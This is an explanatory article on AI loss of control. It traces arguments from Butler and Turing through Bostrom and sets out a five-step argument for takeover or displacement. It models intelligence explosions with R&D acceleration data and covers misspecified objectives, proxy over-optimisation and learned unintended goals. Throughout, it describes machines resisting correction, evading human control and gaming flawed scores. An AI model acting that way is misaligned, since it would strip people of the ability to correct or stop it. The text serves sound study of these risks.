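# Loss of human control to machines more intelligent than humans: the arguments and how they have been weighed

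## The two comparisons and the argument behind them

Loss of human control to machines is the possibility that people build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves and then can no longer direct it, correct it or switch it off. Writers have discussed the prospect since the 1860s, at first as satire and later as a problem in computer science, philosophy and public policy. Some expect it to end in human extinction and others in a slow decline of human influence, while many researchers have thought both outcomes improbable. People often express this worry by comparing AI to Pandora's box or humanity to the dinosaurs. The two comparisons imply different claims, and neither is an argument by itself.

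The Greek poet Hesiod told Pandora's story in *Works and Days*, around 700 BC. After Prometheus stole fire from heaven, Zeus took revenge by sending Pandora, the first woman, to Prometheus' brother Epimetheus. She opened a large storage jar (a later mistranslation turned it into a box), and toil, sickness and other evils escaped before she could close it, leaving only hope inside. The story is useful in the debate on AI because once the jar is open, its contents can't be put back. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this comparison in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), writing that the Pandora's boxes of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were almost open. He thought ideas couldn't be put back because anyone can copy them, whereas a bomb-maker has to mine and refine uranium. The comparison therefore depends on how easily a technology can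 be copied, and it fits a program that runs on any laptop better than one that needs a guarded building full of scarce chips.

The dinosaurs stand for lost dominance, and one reading of their fate is that it was a sudden blow. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) began a newspaper column on AI, *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, with the asteroid, about ten kilometres across, that struck what is now Mexico and ended their reign. He used it as an example of a natural danger to a whole species, then turned to the dangers that humans create for themselves. The difference is large because people can choose whether to build superior machines, while the dinosaurs had no control over the asteroid.

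An older form of life may also give way slowly to a better-adapted one. The future novelist Samuel Butler (1863), in *Darwin Among the Machines*, supposed that watches might one day replace clocks, which would then "become extinct like the earlier saurians". In the next paragraph he asked what creature would succeed humans. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Joy quoted at length, used an example from mammals. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, he wrote, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would displace people in a completely free market without attacking them, by competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford them.

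### What the terms mean

Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or browsing the web. A superintelligence might only answer questions, and an agent may be quite stupid. The worry is mostly about machines that are both superintelligent and able to act.

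Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems on matters that decide humanity's future. An office program that nobody can stop for an afternoon does not count. Loss of control could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems act against human efforts to stop them. It could also happen through displacement, in which machines do more and more of the working, fighting and administering that gave humans influence, without forcing humans out. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors.

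Loss of control is not by definition an existential catastrophe, because humans might lose control to machines that went on to treat them well. Whether that would count as a collapse of humanity's prospects depends on how much weight one gives to self-government. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give it a great deal of weight in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, where they list the lasting disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

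Recent authors use "loss of control" to mean different things. Barrett and colleagues compare two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A single model that one company can't reliably control could meet the European definition, while the report's definition excludes any lapse that engineers know how to repair. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) instead places each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguishes three degrees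 of loss of control.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a distinction between active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This is similar to the distinction between takeover and displacement. Authors also imagine control being lost at different speeds, from a quick and open seizure of power to a build-up of small weaknesses that reaches a trigger point years later.

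Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry. People care about achieving goals such as eating, and mastery over any particular thing is a means to that. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption of the systems they rely on is enough. This can happen with AI far below superintelligence, so according to the paper, the potential for it has existed for a long time.

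Their definition helps trace causes because it directs attention to the exact point where someone's plans fail. But it is too wide to pick out the danger that Butler and Joy had in mind. If people could already lose control in this sense decades ago, then showing that AI can cause such a loss gives little evidence about whether superior machines would end human self-rule. The narrower meaning, which concerns matters that decide the human future, is the right one for that question.

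### From Butler to Bostrom

Butler's letter appeared in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which usefulness to humans played the part of natural selection. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by making machines more self-regulating every day, and would end up being to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. The tone is satirical, but the letter contains an argument. Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on humans to feed them, mend them and above all reproduce them. He saw the weakness in this reasoning, which was that machinery already helped to make machinery and people had every interest in extending this. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this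 was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

The British mathematician Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion from an engineering proposal in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He argued that one could start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster would press one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would come to favour choices that had turned out well before. If this worked, Turing thought, such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, Butler's later novel on the same theme. Turing gave this conclusion only one sentence and did not explain why or how a machine that had learned from rewards would end up in control, which is what most of the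 later dispute is about.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) explained how machines could outstrip humans. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that such a machine could therefore design better machines than itself. He called the result an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress gets ever faster. Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he did not explain how to make it docile.

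Joy's essay of 2000 began with a conversation in a hotel bar, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Searle's objection may weaken Kurzweil's hope of living on inside a machine, but it does little to answer the fear of losing control, since that loss requires only that machines act effectively, whether or not they are conscious. Joy thought that computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and he stressed that such a robot, unlike a bomb, could copy itself.

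Joy also took up an idea from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that humans would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society became too complex for people to run. Humans would not have handed over power deliberately or lost it in a revolt, but by then switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but still saw merit in the passage. It is an early statement of displacement, and it differs from Moravec's in that people could still switch the machines off but would depend on them too much to do so.

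Few AI researchers of the time shared the alarm. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, convened a panel to consider AI's long-term future. Its members included the well-known researchers Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz. They conferred for several months by email and telephone and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying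 the behaviour of complex computational systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood.

This is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, and weaker evidence about the danger. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and did not explain why the panel was comfortable. One likely reason is that AI was progressing slowly. They described the biologists of 1975 as meeting during a moratorium, under pressure from fast new techniques, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. Scepticism based on slow progress becomes less convincing when progress speeds up, but the panel's request for better ways of verifying behaviour does not depend on the pace.

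*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first full-length systematic treatment of the worry. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can accompany almost any final goal, and that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. A machine with a large enough lead might then shape the future to its own ends, and its makers might get only one chance to set those ends correctly. Butler had argued by analogy with horses and Moravec by analogy with marsupials, whereas Bostrom's case rests on claims about goals and incentives that a critic can examine one at a time.

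### The argument in steps

Put together, these writings yield an argument of five steps.

1. Machines come to surpass humans in nearly all the abilities on which human dominance rests, such as planning, invention and persuasion.
2. The purposes that these machines pursue differ from what their makers or users intended. The usual word for such machines is "misaligned".
3. The machines resist correction, so that people who notice the difference cannot repair it.
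4. The machines prevail over human opposition, or they replace humans in the activities that gave humans influence.
5. Nobody can undo the result.

A takeover requires all of these, but displacement can happen without any resistance to correction, and even if the machines' purposes differ only slightly from ours. Machines that did exactly what their owners asked could still leave most people with nothing to offer that anyone needed.

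The dinosaurs illustrate how a dominant form of life can lose its place, and Pandora's jar illustrates why the loss might be permanent. Neither comparison gives any reason to think that machines would pursue the wrong purposes or resist correction, because an asteroid has no purpose and the evils in the jar were evils before anyone opened it. The argument for expecting a takeover depends on both of these claims, so it needs other support for them.

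A sceptic can reject any step of the argument. Acemoglu doubted that machines would surpass humans soon, and thought it less likely still that a superintelligence would destroy civilisation; he wanted the public to attend to job losses, surveillance and misinformation instead. Many others have shared his scepticism. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites an AAAI report of March 2025 for which 475 AI researchers answered a survey. Of these, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad human competence. But a researcher could give that answer and still expect general intelligence from some other method, and the survey predates the systems of 2026. Doubts about timing also don't refute the claim that machines will eventually surpass humans. They justify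 worrying later only if that would still leave enough time to prepare.

Someone who accepts that machines will surpass humans may still deny that their purposes would go astray, arguing that engineers choose what to build and can test it before they release it. This objection depends on whether makers can state and instil what they really want, a difficulty that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. Machines would not have to be malicious to take control, and Butler expected his to rule even though they were free of envy and greed. One could also accept that purposes will sometimes go wrong but hold that people will correct them, since a program has no evident stake in its own survival and humans own the power stations. Kaczynski's passage contains one answer to this, that a switch is of no use to people who cannot live without what it turns off. That answer explains how dependence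 could stop people from turning machines off, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to defend itself.

Those who doubt that machines could prevail can still use Butler's point about mutual need, as long as computers need people to mine, build and repair. Moravec allowed that politics could be another obstacle, since governments can tax the robot industries to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Stix and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree, which leaves room for a loss of control that is grave but reversible. Joy himself believed that governments could still give up the most dangerous research before its results spread.

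A reader may also accept all five steps but deny that the outcome is bad. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that people would merge with machines gradually and get used to it; he had already said that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Butler wrote, perhaps with some irony, that humans would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, questions whether control is always good to have, since control over others can amount to slavery. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do cannot settle these disagreements about value.

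## How machines could pass human ability, and how fast

The first step of the argument is that machines surpass humans in the abilities that make humans dominant. How quickly this would happen matters nearly as much as whether it can, because the speed determines how long people have to notice and fix a mistake.

### Why human ability need not be a ceiling

Human intelligence stopped where it did largely because of biological constraints, not because it reached the limits of thought. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about twenty watts and learn almost everything afresh in each generation. A machine can fill a building and draw on a power station. It can also run faster. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through some two billion cycles. This suggests that machines could think much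 faster than people, though not necessarily ten million times faster, since a cycle is not equivalent to a thought.

Copying may matter more than speed. It takes decades to train one physicist, but once an AI model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers how large a workforce those copies could form. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million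 researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error, whereas the leading companies employ a few thousand.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts researchers without accounting for differences in talent, and Chan and colleagues concede that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

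Machines can also share what they learn. When engineers train a large network, thousands of chips work through different data and merge the resulting changes, so the finished model has learned from all of it. People pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a great deal. Hinton has stressed this difference since 2023. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the gap between the best AI and Albert Einstein would close, "maybe not in the next few years", but over about twenty years.

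None of this guarantees that machines will pass people at everything. But it would be odd for progress to stop at the level of a good human researcher, because many copies of a system that reached that level could immediately be put to work on research.

### Good's argument as a growth model

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that it might not. Each machine could design a better one but take longer than its predecessor did, because the easy improvements would already have been made. Progress would then continue but slow down.

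A small model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that A grows as cumulative research effort raised to some power r, and that AI systems supply all the effort, so that doubling A doubles the effort put in each month. Doubling A requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the effort now arrives twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives these results:

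| r | Length of successive doublings (months) | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, ... | about 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, ... | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, ... | unlimited |

When r is above 1, the machines' contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and when r is below 1, the reverse is true. Progress would still be fast if r were 1, since ten doublings in ten years would make the software about a thousand times better. If r were 0.5, the software would double between three and four times in the same period.

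The 41 months can't be taken literally, because infinitely many doublings would have to fit into them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He treats the infinity as physicists treat a singularity, as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before that date. Such a model can still be useful if it fits well over a large range before it fails.

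Ord also identifies a likely candidate for the missing force, which he calls the generation time. This is how long it takes to design a system, build it and put it to work on the next one. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite at any finite date, however large each improvement is, though it could still be faster than exponential. Ord adds that models of this type describe more labour rather than greater intelligence, since A measures efficiency. He therefore regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

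### Estimates of r, and the bottlenecks

The best-known estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI research. As Chan and colleagues report them, the central values for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them extend below 1, where progress would fade. Even the central values give quite different forecasts. If the first doubling takes 12 months, all the doublings together take about three and a half years with an r of 1.9, and about nine years with an r of 1.2.

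Chan and colleagues use a slightly richer model, with one exponent for what extra researchers add and another for how much harder ideas become to find. The exponents average 1.40 and 1.01 across the three subfields, which makes each doubling take 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvement. Progress would then become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half.

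The exponent of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6. This is odd, because the economic theory behind the model, as Ord describes it, caps the exponent at 1 since researchers duplicate one another's work. If the exponent is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Whether r is above 1 matters far more than the exponent does.

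The estimates may be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some gains credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting authors of published papers, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

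The simple model also includes only researchers and ideas. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and they spend much of their time waiting for those experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments.

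Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check, and AI research itself has many such checks. Biology has fewer, because cells take time to grow. Training runs can also last three months or more, which sets a limit close to Ord's floor unless engineers keep improving one model instead of starting again.

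Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how partial automation could speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that building a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Some kinds of work also leave little room for improvement. If code already runs calculations at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

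### Where measured progress stands

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace held, by mid-2028 AI systems would manage projects that take experts several months.

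The curve may not show a steady climb in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each multiple of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means that some of the fast early progress on the chart required little improvement in ability, while later gains required more than their multiples suggest.

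A deeper problem is that the tasks have answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are important even though they are few, because choosing what to study and recognising a good argument are a large part of research.

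In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found a similar pattern when he compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. The companies' real tasks were messier, and the tasks AI could handle were far shorter. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence of acceleration.

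Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Code is a poor proxy for research, because a person may still decide what it is for. Anthropic also reports a more informative figure, the share of research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026 at deciding what to do next in a research project, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. This seems to conflict with METR's results on judgement, though picking a good next step in a project under way is probably easier than inventing a useful evaluation. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6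 cannot solve some of the company's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

All these figures come from companies with an interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

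METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind on this several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

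Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

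Some readers took the findings as a sign that the explosion is close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, placed it in 2027 in the title of a November update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it applies a trend measured on checkable tasks to all research, including the parts where METR, two weeks later, found the models weak.

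### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company's progress can speed up without being close to an intelligence explosion, so Cunningham and colleagues look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if people stop adding staff and chips. This depends on the strength of a loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research improves the software. They multiply the strengths of the links in the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

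They estimate that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, which makes the return on research about 1. On the Epoch index, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 0.065 points, so the product passes 1 if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). To compare current progress with that threshold, they take two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the much later Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, about three-fifths of the threshold.

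The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so the average value of each point over the period was probably even lower. But they believe that the value of each point is rising, so recent points may be worth more than the average. Anthropic's staff told METR in October that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the two models were less than five points apart. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and researchers who work faster still have to wait for the same chips. The polls are a reason to repeat the calculation with better data, but not to think that the threshold has been passed.

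Chan and colleagues sound much more alarmed, but the two views may be compatible. They cite an earlier version of the same work and accept that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up starts from full automation, when AI does all the research and every software improvement enlarges the whole workforce, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people and chips still do most of the work. That loop could be weak today and become strong as the human share shrinks. The two groups disagree mainly over how much the last tasks to be automated would hold back the rest, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

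In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have mostly assumed it rather than shown it. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a process, that growth eventually meets physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

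This is decisive against Good's "unquestionably". It is less so against the newer models, which already account for ideas getting harder to find and whose results depend on whether the research workforce can grow faster than that difficulty. In the chip industry it could not, because better chips did not add engineers, whereas software that can do research does add to the workforce. The estimates of r are poor, but they lean towards the workforce growing faster. Thorstad's demand for evidence still has force, since economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. But he mainly argues against growth that accelerates until machines are many times more intelligent than people. Progress that ran ten times faster for a year and then stalled would be compatible with his argument, and could still take machines well past human ability.

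Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress is more likely to accelerate, in the near term, in narrow abilities that a computer can test than in broad ones. Companies could then have systems far better than any human at programming and mathematics, while progress stayed slow in work where success is hard to define. Human dominance rests on planning and persuasion as well as invention, so such systems would not complete the first step of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a narrow lead becoming a broad one, for instance if such a system discovered algorithms that learn from very few examples.

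## How a machine can serve its maker's purpose badly

A machine more capable than any human would still be harmless if it did what people wanted, so the second step of the argument needs a reason to expect the machine's purposes to differ from people's. People might give it the wrong goal, or give it the right one and still get a machine that pursues something else. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

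### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based his warning partly on checkers programs. These programs adjusted their strategy using records of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that machines could exceed their designers' limitations, and that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

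Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as worded. A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs' story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener also gave more modern examples. A factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy, and a machine trained on war games might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival.

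In these cases, people describe their purpose incompletely, and they cannot intervene once the machine has started because it acts too fast or they learn of the trouble too late. Wiener compared this inability to intervene to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they have no sense of where their limbs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to use it. Anyone in that position, he wrote, had better be sure of having given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a 1964 passage reprinted in The Marginalian (2019), he again grouped magic with machines as things "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

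One of his tales does not fit this pattern. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman breaks a seal and frees a genie who has vowed to destroy him. The danger comes from a purpose the genie already had, not from a badly phrased wish.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made King Midas the usual example of a badly stated wish. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell blamed such failures on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He argues that nobody can state an objective completely and correctly, or foresee the harm a superhuman machine would do with a faulty one. He gives the example of social-media algorithms that learn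 to increase clicks by changing their users' preferences.

Better engineering may not be enough to make a robot's reward fully capture what its maker wants. Economists and lawyers have long known that no contract covers every case. Contracts still work because people know what their community regards as wrongful and count that against an action when deciding what to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the gaps in a robot's reward are just as fundamental, and that engineers will have to give robots some way of filling them as people do.

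### Why stronger optimisation makes a flawed score worse

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a test score or a number of clicks. People rely on proxies because they often work well at first. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when pursuing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off.

Suppose there are 100 units of some resource. People value two things, which receive a units and b units. The true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit given to either thing adds less than the one before. The machine's score is √a alone. At the start a and b are 10 each, and 80 units are unused. The last column of the table covers a different case, in which people cannot live without b.

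| Allocation | Machine's score, √a | True value, √a + √b | True value if b is vital, √a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: a = 10, b = 10, 80 idle | 3.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Idle units go to a: a = 90, b = 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Most of b goes to a: a = 99, b = 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| All of b goes to a: a = 100, b = 0 | 10 | 10 | no lower limit |

While idle units remain, the score and the true value rise together, so anyone who saw only this stage would think the score was a good one. Once the idle units run out, the machine can raise its score only by taking from b. The last 10 units add 0.5 to the score but reduce the true value by 2.6. A weak machine might never get this far, perhaps because the owners of b can defend it, but a stronger machine could. An error in the score that did no harm for years can therefore become harmful just because the machine has improved.

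With square roots, the damage is limited. People who lose all of b end up at 10, which is better than the 6.3 they started with but worse than the 14.1 from an even split. The last column replaces √b with the natural logarithm of b, which falls without limit as b approaches zero. No amount of a can then make up for losing b, as would be true if b were breathable air.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their main condition is, roughly, that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad. If something missing from the score can also fall far enough, a machine that fully optimises any incomplete score will eventually push human welfare below any given level. They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community,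 but score only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

The proof assumes a machine that never stops optimising and a world in which more of one good thing always leaves fewer resources for the others. In reality, good things often support one another. Healthy workers make more bottles, so a machine scored on the number of bottles made would have some reason to protect the workers' health, but only while it needed workers.

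A score can also fail because of a very small error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that rewards the end people want but also gives slight credit for a means to it. In its main example, reaching the end earns a large reward but then commits the machine to a very long time in an ordinary state. The machine therefore gets a higher average score by staying with the means and never reaching the end, like a person who keeps earning money but never spends it.

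Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. A machine could leave alone everything its score does not mention, but that is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of those things. Or people could keep changing the score. In the example, someone who checked when a had reached 90 would find that an extra unit of b was worth three times as much as one of a, and could switch the score to √b until a and b were equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated changes like this make people steadily better off, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. People must also remain able to change the score, which a capable machine might have reasons to prevent.

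Russell's remedy is to do without a fixed score. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he proposed that a machine start out uncertain about what people value and learn about it by watching their choices, without ever becoming completely certain.

### Goals that nobody stated

Both the example and the proof assume that the machine pursues the score its makers chose. But engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it, and during training it acquires a goal, or a set of habits that has much the same effect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Another program, meant to detect pneumonia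 in X-rays, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. The reward for collecting the coin was sound, but the program learned a different goal that earned the same reward, and nobody could tell the two goals apart while the coin stayed in its usual place.

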